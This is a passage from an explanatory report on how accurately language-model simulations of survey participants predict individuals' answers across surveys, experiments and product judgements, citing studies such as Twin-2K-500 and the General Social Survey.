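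The interviews covered the survey's questions about everyday behaviour well but contained almost nothing relevant to the games, so the results don't show that attitudes are predictable and behaviour isn't. Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring a person's choice in the games in only 5.5 percent of cases. Fine-tuning on other participants' choices didn't reveal much hidden information either. The error was 0.24 with interviews and surveys and 0.25 with demographics, and both fine-tuned models gave nearly everyone the same answer. In the one-trait model, the loading *b* may be small, which would mean that knowing someone's life story and opinions is little help in predicting how she divides $5.

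The models' choices were closer than people's to those that would earn the most money, and adding personal data didn't correct this.

### Classic experiments in Twin-2K-500

In the test by Toubia and colleagues, the questions to be predicted differ more from those the simulator has answers to. For each of 2,058 people, the simulator received the person's answers to 412 questions, most of them from personality scales, and had to predict their answers to the 88 questions in the experiments and the pricing study.

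With the full records, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had an individual-level accuracy of 71.7 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for the retest. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 88 percent, about the same as for Park and colleagues' interviews. But random guessing scores 59.2 percent here, which is a normalized accuracy of 72 percent. GPT-4.1 mini closes 56 percent of the gap between random guessing and the retest.

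That figure can't be compared with the shares above, which are measured from a demographics-only baseline. Toubia and colleagues tested a dozen ways of building the simulator, but none used demographics alone, so their test doesn't show how much of the 12.5-point gain over guessing comes from knowing more about a person than their demographics. It may be very little. In 19 later studies on participants from the same pool, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found almost no difference in accuracy between simulations given a person's full record and those given only demographics.

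On some questions, the simulated people's answers varied less than the real people's. One question describes a flu that kills 10 percent of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of their simulated counterparts did. In a choice between two lotteries, every simulated person took the safer one, while the real people were split.

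When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the simulated people gave the correct number, 54. The question was meant to test whether mentioning an arbitrary number beforehand would sway their estimates, but an arbitrary number can't sway someone who knows the answer. The model's own knowledge or preferences determined the answers to all of these questions, almost regardless of whose record was in the prompt.

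The other ways of building the simulator made little difference. Using other models, a different data format, step-by-step reasoning or fine-tuning on 500 participants always gave scores between 67.9 and 71.9 percent. Replacing the full record with a summary reduced accuracy by almost 4 points. The models are from 2025, and stronger ones may do better, but Park and colleagues' results suggest checking whether any improvement also appears when the simulator is given only demographics.

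### A German household panel

Kinzinger and Hartmann simulated 500 people using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984 and whose data were not collected for building simulators. Its 2023 wave had 949 usable questions per person. They put 38 demographic questions in every prompt and randomly divided the rest into 728 for conditioning and 183 for testing. They used three open-weight models small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

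The highest accuracy and the highest correlation came from different models. Both models received all the data as raw questions and answers and reasoned before responding.

| Model | Data | Accuracy | Between-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Demographics | 74.8% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 | All | 78.8% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 | Demographics | 71.7% | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 | All | 76.7% | 0.59 |

Adding 728 answers raised accuracy by only 4 or 5 points but nearly doubled Qwen 3's correlation. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss most of this gain and choose the model that is worse at telling people apart. Kinzinger and Hartmann don't compare their simulators with a retest, so we can't calculate how much of the gap the added answers closed.

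Personal data helped most on questions where the typical answer predicted individuals' answers poorly. In one set of runs with Qwen 3, the full data added 8.6 points on the third of questions that the model answered worst without personal data, and 2.2 points on the third it answered best.

Averaged over all models and settings, the first quarter of the 728 answers surprisingly left accuracy unchanged, though it raised the correlation by about 0.05. Most of the improvement came from the middle half, which added 4.3 points of accuracy and 0.17 of correlation. The last quarter added about one point of accuracy and less than 0.01 of correlation.

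A longer prompt probably helps because it is more likely to include the few questions closely related to each target. If the models were mainly locating people on a few broad traits, the first 182 answers should have provided most of the benefit. Kinzinger and Hartmann got much the same results whether they added the most varied questions first or added questions in random order, which also fits the explanation that closely related questions matter most. They did not test choosing questions by their relevance to the target.

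The subject matter probably helped too. About two thirds of the test questions concern migration, housing, employment or income, and only seven of the 183 concern attitudes, values or personality. Facts about a person's circumstances are closely related, so you can tell a lot about someone's wages from her working hours, for example. A correlation of 0.59 on such questions is a good result, but it is weak evidence about how well the same models would predict a person's moral views.

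### Related questions, answering habits and familiar surveys

When Park and colleagues' survey simulator predicts someone's view of sex before marriage, its input still includes that person's view of sex between people in their early teens. The researchers found no two synonymous survey questions, but Opus 5.5 classified 5.5 percent of the target answers as stated in the person's other answers, and 55 percent as either stated or implied. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicate questions before dividing the rest into given and held-out sets, but a random division still puts related questions in both sets.

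People also carry answering habits from one question to another in the same format. Some avoid the ends of a rating scale and others favour them. A simulator that copies this habit will predict other ratings better, even if it has no more information about what the person thinks. The interview simulator is a check on this because it sees no ratings. It does as well as the survey simulator on the General Social Survey, so habits can't explain most of the gain there. They may matter more on the Big Five, where the two simulators have almost the same profile correlation but the survey simulator has a smaller average error, 0.49 against 0.57.

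The models' training data probably also includes material about these surveys. The General Social Survey has run for half a century, and its questions and results are public. Training on the typical answers, or on how they differ between groups, raises a model's score with or without personal data, so subtracting the demographics-only score removes most of that advantage. The subtraction doesn't remove the advantage of training on which answers tend to go together. Those correlations help only when the model is given a person's other answers, so their effect looks like person-specific signal, and they won't be available for a question that no survey has asked.

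Toubia and colleagues published their full dataset in 2025, including the file of correct responses, so newer models may have been trained on the participants' own answers and could score well partly from memory. Park and colleagues and the German panel both restrict access to individual records, so this is much less likely for their participants.

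## Predicting answers on topics the data does not cover

Accuracy falls much further when a topic is new to everyone in the data than when it is new only to the person being simulated. If a nurse has never mentioned factory farming but thousands of other people have given their views on it, a model can learn from them which attitudes go with which views. If nobody has answered a question about the topic, the model has only the wording and its general knowledge of the subject.

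### Three degrees of missing data

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, tested both situations on 3,699 questions and 68,846 respondents from the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, which surveyed different people in each wave. They reduced every answer to yes or no, so "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as the same answer. They hid about a tenth of the data at a time, in three ways.

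| What they hid | Who else had answered the question | AUC | Correct answers | Predicted share of yes answers within 5 points of the real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Other people in the same year | 0.868 | 78.3% | 91.9% |
| A question for a whole year | People in other years | 0.862 | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| A question in every year | Nobody | 0.701 | 64.8% | 17.5% |

The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher chance of "yes" to a randomly chosen answer that was really yes than to a randomly chosen answer that was really no. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

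The model represents the question, the person and the year as three embeddings of 50 numbers each. For the question, Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, reads the text, and a trained layer compresses its output to 50 numbers. The lists for people and years start out random, and training adjusts them until they help predict the known answers, so people who answer alike tend to end up with similar lists. The three lists are then joined into one, x₀, which goes through three "cross layers". Each of these computes

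xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (W xₗ + b) + xₗ

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and training sets W and b. The multiplication lets the effect of one feature depend on another. For example, conservatism can matter more for a question about vaccine mandates during a pandemic than before one. A few ordinary layers then turn the result into a probability of yes.

Hiding a question for a whole year hardly affects the AUC, but hiding the question in every year lowers the AUC by a further 0.16. Other analyses in the paper give somewhat lower AUCs, 0.829 when the question is hidden for one year and 0.671 when it is hidden in every year, but the difference is again 0.16.

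Kim and Lee also removed whole modules (blocks of questions on one subject, such as the environment or family roles) but kept the answers people gave in other years. The predicted share of yes answers was still within 5 percentage points of the real share 72.8 percent of the time. For a question on same-sex marriage, they removed the 50 questions most strongly correlated with it, including those on abortion and premarital sex, and the AUC fell only slightly.

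So a person's answers on other topics can largely replace her missing answers on a topic if other people's answers show how the topics are connected. But the evidence for individuals is thin, because the module test scores only population shares, and views on same-sex marriage are linked to many other opinions.

### Why new questions are so much harder

Much of the difficulty is in predicting how people in general will answer. The correlation between the predicted and real shares of yes answers is above 0.98 for questions that people answered in other years and 0.68 for questions that nobody has answered.

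This also affects the AUC, because most of the pairs it compares come from different questions. A model that predicts only from how popular each statement is will score well above 0.5. When Kim and Lee shuffled the lists of numbers between people in the test with hidden years, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720, so more than half of the model's advantage over guessing didn't depend on having the right person's data. The 0.720 is slightly higher than the 0.701 for new questions, which means the model did about as well with the wrong person's data and other people's answers to the question as it did with the right person's data and no answers to the question.

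The shuffle covered only hidden years, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.701 comes from person-specific signal. The drop of 0.16 could come mostly from misjudging the general level or mostly from losing that signal.

The choice of language model mattered only for new questions. With hidden answers or hidden years, the three language models tested scored within 0.01 of each other. On new questions, the AUC was 0.573 with RoBERTa-large (the smallest), 0.661 with GPT-J and 0.701 with Alpaca. All three are small by current standards, so a modern model would probably do better.

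A comparison with larger models shows how much the choice of personal data matters. On the 2018 survey, Kim and Lee prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a person's demographics, party and ideology, then added ten of that person's other answers.

| What the prompt contains | GPT-4o, correct answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, party and ideology | 63.8% | 65.5% |
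| The same, plus ten random answers | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| The same, plus the ten answers most correlated with the target | 70.3% | 70.1% |

Ten random answers, mostly about other subjects, add almost nothing to accuracy. Ten closely related answers add about 5 or 6 points, but finding them requires other people's answers to the target question. Those don't exist for a topic that is new to everyone, so the row with random answers is probably more realistic there.

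Even the score of 0.701 is probably too high for a truly new topic. Kim and Lee chose the hidden questions at random, so the training data still contained questions very similar to most of them. For instance, the survey has asked whether homosexual couples "have the right to marry" and, in other years, whether they "should have the right to marry". Kim and Lee warn that their test doesn't cover subjects the survey has never asked about, such as attitudes to K-pop.

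### Which opinions and people are easier to predict

Kim and Lee also calculated the AUC separately for each question in the test with hidden years. This removes the advantage of knowing which statements are popular, because it compares only people who answered the same question.

Opinions that correlate with political ideology are easier to predict, but that correlation explains only about 5 percent of the variation in the model's AUC scores. The model predicts private prayer, traditional views of gender roles and tolerance of socialist teachers well, with an AUC of at least 0.85, although these barely correlate with ideology. Trust in the news media and feelings about differences in wealth correlate strongly with ideology, but the model scores only 0.52 and 0.51 on them. A plausible reason is that the survey has many other questions about religion and few that reflect what makes people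 trust the news media.

The statement "I consider myself pro-choice" has an AUC of 0.797, while "I consider myself pro-life" has 0.388. A score that far below 0.5 means the model tended to rank people who disagreed with the statement above people who agreed. About 60 percent of the survey's questions appear in only one year. If the pro-life statement is one of them, the model had only its wording to predict from once that year was hidden, and embeddings often place a statement close to its opposite. This error is worse than predicting without personal data, because the model confidently gives many people the reverse of their view.

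Some people are also easier to predict than others. The AUC is 0.028 higher for people with a graduate degree than for people who didn't finish high school, and 0.013 higher for the top income group than for the bottom one. It is also higher for white respondents than for racial minorities, and for strong partisans than for independents. A simpler method that does not use the wording of the questions shows similar gaps, so bias in the language model's training text is unlikely to be the main cause. The opinions of the groups that are easier to predict may be more closely connected, or the survey may contain more people like them.

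In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse gave a well-known explanation of why the connections would differ. As *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* summarises it, he argued that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected and that consistent ideology is concentrated among the politically engaged. Later researchers attributed part of the apparent inconsistency to measurement error, which suggests that many of these loosely connected opinions are real and stable.

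If Converse was right, most people's views on one political topic are weak evidence about their views on another. A good simulator should therefore make cautious predictions about new topics, especially for people who pay little attention to politics.

### Reading too much into party

Language models tend to do the opposite. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* compared simulated and real answers in three American surveys, using Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each simulated person had an age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows the range across seven combinations of model and survey. A value of 1 would match the human sample.

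| Statistic | Simulated value divided by human value |
|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on different topics | 1.6 to 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 2.5 to 7.6 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.41 to 0.91 |

The correlation between topics differs by less than 10 percent between two samples of real people. One of the surveys asked about subjects as different as climate policy and veterans' health care, so a person's answer on one should be only weakly related to their answer on the other. In the simulations, one answer strongly predicts the other because both follow from the person's party.

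The newest and probably strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most extreme on all four measures. But it was tested on only one survey, and it answered all of a person's questions in a single response, which may have encouraged it to be consistent. Still, nothing here suggests that the problem disappears as models improve. Adjusting the simulated answers to match the overall human distribution on each question didn't solve the problem. On the survey that included climate and veterans' care, the correlations between topics were still 1.5 times the human level for Qwen and 2.4 times for Gemma.

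Party may dominate these simulations partly because the prompts contain so little else. Zhang and Ma tested richer prompts by having simulators of the Twin-2K-500 participants fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire, with prompts ranging from demographics alone to nearly the whole record. They then measured how strongly each item was connected to other items on the same trait. More than half of the items differed significantly from the human data, and often the simulated connections were stronger. None of the prompts, not even the fullest, reproduced the human pattern. In a second dataset with a different questionnaire, fewer than half of the items differed. So richer data doesn't reliably stop simulated people from being more consistent than real ones, at least within personality traits.

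### Opinion changes that never happened

Inventing a life story for each person or telling the model to avoid stereotypes weakens these correlations, but with Qwen this happens because each simulated person answers more randomly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* measured this using a survey that asked people the same questions twice, ten days apart, and counted how often a person's two answers fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. Real people switched sides 8.1 percent of the time, compared with 14.9 to 18.1 percent for simulated people, depending on the method.

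A company that ran this simulation twice would see about twice as much opinion change as in real life, even though the simulated people were the same. With the Gemma model, however, nearly every kind of simulated person changed opinion less often than real people did.

The study also raised the probability of each simulated person's most likely answers, so that Qwen's simulated people answered about as consistently as real ones. The correlations between their answers to different questions then moved much further from the human pattern. The randomness in the original answers had masked the excessive correlation without adding any realistic differences between people.

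The study's own method, which gives each simulated person stable deviations from the party line, lowered switching to 7.4 percent with Qwen, close to the human rate. With Gemma the rate was only 0.4 percent, so the simulated people almost never changed their minds.

### Falling back on a generic answer

A simulator can also fail by not using the information it has about the person. Di Cursi and colleagues tested this with 125 Facebook users who had shared their posts and taken a personality test. GPT-4 and three small open models read each user's posts, about 870 words on average, and filled in a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The models also filled it in without any posts, which gives their default answers, or the model prior.

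When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its average error on openness, measured from 1 to 5, was 0.58 without the posts and 0.50 with them. Two of the small models had an error of 0.47 without reading any posts. A low error was easy to achieve because half of these users scored 4.25 or higher, so a simulator that rates everyone as fairly open will usually be close.

GPT-4's error was largest for the users whose real openness scores were lowest. When it had the users' posts, its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Its answers for the least open users were worse than random draws from a typical population.

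The largest improvement from adding posts was in Llama 3.1's error on agreeableness, which fell from 1.33 to 0.68 when the model answered the whole questionnaire at once. But Mistral, answering item by item, had an error of 0.54 on that trait without any posts. The posts may mainly have corrected a bad default in Llama, and gains of this kind are weak evidence that a model has understood a particular person.

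Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each user's actual trait scores in place of the posts. With these scores, GPT-4 gave fairly consistent answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. It could play a personality described to it, so its main difficulty was inferring the personality from what people wrote. Giving the models more text didn't reliably help. These models are old and the sample is small, so current models may extract more from the same posts, but they still need to be compared with an empty prompt.

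Zhang and Ma found a similar pull towards the middle in newer models. They subtracted each real answer from the simulated one and measured how this error changed as the real answer rose. A slope of 0 means no pull towards the middle, and a slope of −1 means everyone gets the same answer. The slopes were always negative, but closest to 0 when the prompt contained the full record. Simulators did almost as well when given only demographics, the experiments, and the parts of the record that correlated above 0.5 with the personality traits. Those given only demographics, or only the experiments, distinguished less well between people. As with the ten correlated answers in the General Social Survey, the relevance of the data mattered more than the amount.

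Some pull towards the middle is correct, however. The best possible predictor's slope is the share of variance it explains minus 1, so if a person's data can explain only 30 percent of the variance in an answer, the ideal slope is −0.7. A generic answer is a failure when the model doesn't use relevant information in the data, but on a distant topic it may be the best answer available.

### Telling the two failures apart

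In the earlier example of the nurse and the distant seven-point question, the best prediction is 4.36. A simulator that falls back on the generic answer predicts 4, and one that reads too much into her trust in institutions predicts 5.08. The second prediction is twice as far off, though it sounds more like a real insight into her.

A simulation can make the first mistake and still score well on accuracy, or make the second and still score well on between-person correlation. Exaggeration shows up in the size of the errors and in answers that correlate more highly across topics than real people's answers do.

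The remedies also differ. A simulator that gives generic answers needs more relevant data, or a model that makes better use of it. One that exaggerates needs its predictions moved back towards the average. How far to move them depends on how strongly the topics are actually connected, which can't be measured directly when nobody has answered the question.

Both failures can occur in the same simulation. The models that gave too much weight to party also gave generic answers, one for each party instead of one for the whole population. Too little variation within parties and too much between them can cancel out, so the overall spread of answers may look realistic. Measuring the spread within each party reveals the problem.

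## New experiments run on the same people and their simulations

Held-out survey answers usually come from the same few weeks as the conditioning data. A harder test is to invite people back months later for experiments largely unrelated to the original survey, and to run the same experiments on their simulations.

Peng and colleagues at Columbia University ran new experiments on participants in Twin-2K-500 and their simulations, in a project that *Science Advances* published in 2026. Researchers from different areas of social science contributed 19 studies on their own subjects, with 164 outcomes, all registered in advance. The outcomes include how likely people are to share a news story, how fair they find an advertising campaign and whether they would apply for a particular job. Some studies repeat published experiments, while others come from unpublished work or are new. Between April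 and June 2025, 1,784 people took part in an average of seven or eight studies each.

Each simulator received the person's answers to all 500 questions in the original survey and then saw the same version of each new question as the person. The 500 questions include the classic experiments and the pricing study, which Toubia and colleagues had held back for testing. The main results use OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

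For most of these targets, the experiment is new, the topic is often new too, and a few months have passed since the original survey, so a drop in fidelity could have several causes.

### The same accuracy, a slightly better correlation

| What the simulator sees | Individual-level accuracy | Between-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.145 |
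| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, for comparison | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Adding a person's 486 other answers to 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant. The correlation improved more clearly, but only to 0.197, which means the simulated answers account for about 4 percent of the variance in the real ones.

The correlation for simulators with no personal data is above zero because people often saw different versions of a question, for example in different conditions of an experiment. A model given the version each person saw can predict some of the differences between people's answers without any other information about them. This also raises the 0.145 and the 0.197, so the gain of about 0.05 between them is a better measure of what the record adds.

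To calculate the share of the gap closed, we need to know how consistently people answer these questions, but there is no general retest of the new studies. The nearest substitute is the 81.7 percent retest accuracy on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks. With that figure, the full record closes 0.2 points of a 7.1-point gap, or about 3 percent. Any retest accuracy between 78 and 90 percent gives a share between 1 and 6 percent.

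The choice of benchmark matters more for correlation. One scale from the original survey, a measure of how much people like minimalism, was repeated in the new studies, and people's scores about four and a half months apart correlate at 0.75. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the retest correlation was 0.44. The record closes about 9 percent of the gap if the benchmark is 0.75 and 18 percent if it is 0.44. With either benchmark, the simulations miss most of what is stable and distinctive about people's answers.

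Results for some of the 164 outcomes differ greatly from the average. In one study, participants rated how much they felt a lack of control. Using the full record raised the correlation on this question from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 89.2 to 90.7 percent. The original survey includes a question about whether people are depressed and many others about personality and mood, so it probably contains much more information about this feeling than about most of the other outcomes.

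Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, two versions of Google's Gemini, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original survey, but none was significantly better than plain GPT-4.1. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on 10 million human choices from psychology experiments, did worse. The best correlation, 0.232, came from setting GPT-4.1's temperature to 0, so it chose its most probable answer instead of picking partly at random.

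All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But Gemini 3 Pro, though much newer than GPT-4.1, did not do significantly better.

### Which outcomes were easier to predict

Peng and colleagues labelled each outcome by subject and type, then used a regression to see which labels go with a higher or lower correlation.

| Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|
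| Thinking and reasoning | Politics |
| People's use of technology | Questions with a socially desirable answer |
| Personality, conflict and helping others | Judgements of whether something is good or bad |
| Answers on a rating scale | Questions whose wording varied between people |

Much of this fits the idea that predictions are more accurate when the data is more relevant. The original survey has 279 questions on personality and 85 on cognitive ability, but little about politics beyond party and ideology. Party and ideology should still help, so the low political correlations may partly reflect how the model uses them. In a study of hidden fees and surcharges, conservatives supported regulation less than liberals did, as expected, but the simulations exaggerated liberals' support.

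These comparisons are fragile because the regression has 19 explanatory variables and the outcomes come from only 19 studies. Only 12 outcomes are political, so a single study on politics with unusually difficult questions could account for much of the apparent effect of the topic.

The study on minimalism is one of the easiest cases for a simulator, because the prompt includes the person's answers to the minimalism scale. About 200 people chose between minimalist rooms and cluttered or colourful ones, and the simulators chose between written descriptions of the same rooms. People who scored higher on the scale tended to prefer the minimalist rooms, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.56, compared with 0.57 to 0.65 in the simulations. The simulations reproduced the link but exaggerated it, as other models did with the link between party and political opinions.

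At the other extreme, the simulators' ratings of how creative ideas were had no significant correlation with the ratings of the people they represented. In a study of online advertising, simulators and people ranked the advertising practices similarly by how much they violate privacy, but individuals' scores had almost no correlation with those of their simulators, so the simulations gave little indication of who minds more.

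When the record contained no relevant facts, the model sometimes gave the same answer for nearly everyone. For example, almost all of the simulated people said their father had only finished high school.

Accuracy also varied between people, and was higher for those with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Kim and Lee found strong partisans easier to predict, but they used AUC, which favours people with firm views. Accuracy scores tend to be higher for people who answer near the middle of the scale, because simulators tend to answer there too.

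### How much the data could predict

The correlation of 0.197 could mean that fidelity falls sharply on new experiments, or that the simulator is already predicting about as well as this data allows. To find out, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, the decision-tree method mentioned earlier, on real answers to the new questions. For each of the 106 outcomes with more than 650 participants, they gave it the records and answers of some participants and had it predict the answers of the rest.

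XGBoost has a large advantage here because it learns from other people's answers to the same question, while the question is new to the language model. Even so, XGBoost needed answers from about 180 participants to match the simulators' correlation, and with 650 participants its correlation was still below 0.29.

The simulators in this comparison ran at temperature 0, where their correlation averages 0.232 over all 164 outcomes. The sets of outcomes differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the simulators seem fairly close to what XGBoost could extract from the same records. A model that was simply bad at new questions would have been much further behind.

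This makes it unlikely that the correlation is low mainly because the language model is unfamiliar with the questions. It seems to be low mostly because the records contain little information about these outcomes, as when *b* is small in the one-trait model.

But 0.29 is not a firm limit. With 500 known answers and at most 650 people to learn from, XGBoost probably misses many weak but real connections, and it doesn't use the meaning of the questions. A language model that used both the questions' meaning and other people's answers might do better than a method that used only one of them. Some of the unpredicted variation is also noise that no method could predict, and retesting people on the new studies would show how much.

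This counts as fidelity decay if the same records predict answers to more familiar questions well, even though the model isn't to blame for the loss of person-specific signal. If people's choices in experiments are hard to predict from any survey, the distance between the experiments and the data may have little to do with the loss. Park and colleagues' economic games are some evidence for the second explanation, because the between-person correlation was only 0.11 even though the games are famous.

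The simulators do less well when judged by accuracy. XGBoost needed data from only about 75 participants to match them, probably because even a small sample shows roughly how people in general answer a question, while the language model has to estimate this without such data. Its estimates were often wrong. For a typical outcome, the average simulated answer was 0.35 standard deviations away from the average human answer, about the error you would expect from asking eight to ten people. Such errors account for part of the loss of accuracy on new questions.

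### When a narrow spread is correct

The simulated answers varied less than the real ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated answers based on a person's full record differed from that person's real answers by 0.25 on average, but by only 0.13 from the model's answers based on demographics and 0.18 from its answers based on no personal data.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the simulators rely too much on stereotypes and the model's default answers. They suggest judging future simulators partly by whether their answers vary as much as people's do. This makes sense for simulating a population, but it can conflict with predicting individuals.

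For example, if a person's data supports a correlation of at most 0.29 with her answer, the predictions with the smallest squared error have only 29 percent of the standard deviation of real answers. Adding random variation until the spread matches that of real answers would lower the correlation to 0.29², or about 0.08. The improvement at temperature 0 fits this, since it came from removing some of the randomness.

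### Famous experiments and unfamiliar ones

If novelty itself reduces fidelity, simulators should do better on published experiments than on new ones. Peng and colleagues classify only five of the 164 outcomes as replications of a known bias, so the most useful comparisons are within individual studies.

In one study, 600 people made two decisions, each with a default option that took effect unless they changed it. One used a well-known question about organ donation in its original wording. The other was a choice between a green energy supplier and a cheaper one, based on a less famous experiment but with the company names changed.

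| | Organ donation, original wording | Green energy, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Did the default affect people? | No significant effect | Yes |
| Did it affect the simulations? | Yes, strongly | No significant effect |
| Individual choices predicted correctly | 58% | 69% |

The simulations reproduced the published organ donation result, but the real participants did not. When being a donor was the default, 88 percent of the simulated people remained donors, compared with 61 percent of the real ones. The simulations probably matched the published result because the model's training data included the experiment.

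Familiarity did not help the simulators predict individuals. About 59 percent of the real participants chose to be donors, so guessing "donor" for everyone would have been right about as often as the simulators were. The simulators were more accurate on the less familiar question, but that accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of participants made the most common choice.

Another study used new entertainment headlines to repeat an experiment in which asking people to think about accuracy had made them more selective about sharing false headlines. This time the prompt had no reliable effect on the 1,003 participants, but their simulations became more selective, as the earlier research would predict.

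The simulators made a different kind of error on new material. Peng and colleagues wrote new descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans to test the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. The simulators did not reproduce the effect, although people showed it. They predicted 58 percent of individual choices correctly when there were two options, slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. With the inferior option added, they predicted 59 percent correctly, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among three options. But few people should choose an option that is clearly worse than another, so the simulators' advantage over guessing is smaller than that comparison suggests.

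These cases give little support to a simple rule that familiar experiments are easier to simulate. A famous experiment can make a simulator more confident in the typical result, which makes its predictions worse when the participants behave differently.

### Why the earlier test is not a controlled comparison

Measured by the gain in accuracy over random guessing, the simulators did almost as well in the new studies as in the earlier test on the same panel. The gain was 11.9 points in the new studies and 12.5 points on the held-out experiments in the earlier test. Raw accuracy was higher in the new studies, at 74.8 percent compared with 71.7 percent, but random guessing also scores higher on the new questions.

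It is unclear whether the person-specific signal changed, or by how much, because the earlier test had no demographics-only baseline. The new studies also used a larger model, gave it more answers per person, asked questions with different subjects and scales, and took place after more time had passed.

One difference between the tests suggests that accuracy falls as questions become less familiar. In the earlier test, replacing the full record with a summary reduced accuracy by almost 4 points. In the new studies, a summary about a tenth as long as the full record did about as well. Perhaps the exact wording of someone's earlier answers helps predict their answers to closely related questions, while only their broad traits help with distant ones. This is only weak evidence, because the summaries may have differed between the tests.

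A controlled test would use the same people, model and records for familiar and new questions. It would also match the two sets of questions on how consistently people answer them and how well a method such as XGBoost predicts the answers from unrelated records. Any remaining difference in the person-specific signal would then be much better evidence that distance from the data is the cause.

### Judging products that do not exist yet

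The mega-study's records come from a general survey, so a simulator might do better with an interview about the subject of the new questions. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, tested this with 51 American office workers who regularly handle long documents. In a recorded interview, the workers described their jobs, the documents they use and their views on AI tools, speaking for about 43 minutes on average. Within a day, they judged four ideas for new AI products: one that answers questions about a set of documents, one that highlights important passages, one that turns documents into interactive audio, and one that carries out whole tasks. Three days later, they judged the same ideas again.

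The simulators used GPT-4o. For each question, they searched the interview for relevant passages, wrote reflections about the person, and then answered. Wang and Siu compared them with simulators that had only basic facts, such as the person's job, and with simulators that had no personal data.

The ratings included agreement with statements about each product, on a scale from 1 to 7, and likelihood of recommending it, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last two columns of the table show how far the distribution of each set of answers is from that of people's first answers, measured as the average number of scale points answers would have to move to make the two distributions identical.

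| Source of the answers | Exact matches with the person | Distance, 1 to 7 scale | Distance, 0 to 10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with interview and basic facts | 30.0% | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Simulator with basic facts | 25.9% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Simulator with no personal data | 25.6% | 1.06 | 1.68 |
| The same people, three days later | 44.6% | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Simulators given the interviews produced a distribution of ratings on the 1 to 7 scale that was almost as close to the real group's as the real group's own ratings were three days later. Simulators given no personal data rated nearly every product 6 out of 7 and 8 out of 10, so their distributions were much less realistic.

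The match for individuals was far worse. Using the interview closed about 22 percent of the gap in exact matches between the simulator given basic facts and the retest. It also slightly lowered the average error, but the differences between the three kinds of simulator were not statistically significant. The interviews seem to have given the simulated group a realistic mix of enthusiasts and sceptics without reliably assigning those views to the right people. The distances in the table don't measure that assignment, since they would stay the same if the simulated answers were shuffled among the 51 workers.

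Wang and Siu also report profile correlations, calculated across questions for each person. Simulators given no personal data scored slightly higher on these than those given the interviews.

When retested after three days, people repeated fewer than half of their own ratings, compared with about 80 percent of their answers to the General Social Survey after two weeks. Some of this difference is due to the larger number of options on the rating scale, but people may also not have settled opinions about products they have never used. If someone forms an opinion while answering, an earlier interview can reveal less about it.

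Giving the simulator more of the interview didn't help much either. In one set of runs, the average error was 1.35 points when it retrieved one exchange from the transcript, 1.24 with four exchanges and still 1.24 with 64. The sample is small. GPT-4o is also an old model, so a current model given the whole transcript might find more relevant information in it.

People's spoken comments suggest what the simulators missed. About 30 percent of the workers rejected the audio product outright, but only one simulated worker came close to doing so. One person said the product was designed for phones, but they worked mostly on a computer. Another preferred reading to listening. The simulators tended to raise concerns about accuracy and privacy, no matter whom they represented. The interview script included questions for everyone about accuracy and privacy, but none about whether they liked audiobooks.

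## Predicting group results in published and unpublished experiments

A simulator that barely distinguishes between participants may still predict an experiment's result, because that result is a difference between group averages. For example, researchers might randomly assign people to read either a message about climate change or an unrelated text. The average treatment effect is the mean answer of those who read the message minus the mean answer of those who read the other text.

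Subtracting one group's average from the other's mostly removes two kinds of error. Errors about individual people average out within each group, and if the model overestimates everyone's concern about the climate by ten points, the difference between the groups stays the same.

Suppose the message raises concern by 0.2 standard deviations. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045, so the effect is easy to detect. But a model that predicted the effect perfectly, and had no other information about the participants, would account for only 1 percent of the variance in their answers, which corresponds to a between-person correlation of 0.10.

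### Results the model may have read

Language models learn from public text, including journal articles and news stories about them. If the training data includes an experiment's result, a model may be reproducing that result rather than predicting it. Researchers call this contamination. The simulations of the organ donation experiment are a likely example. The usual remedy is to test a model on studies whose results became public after its training data ended.

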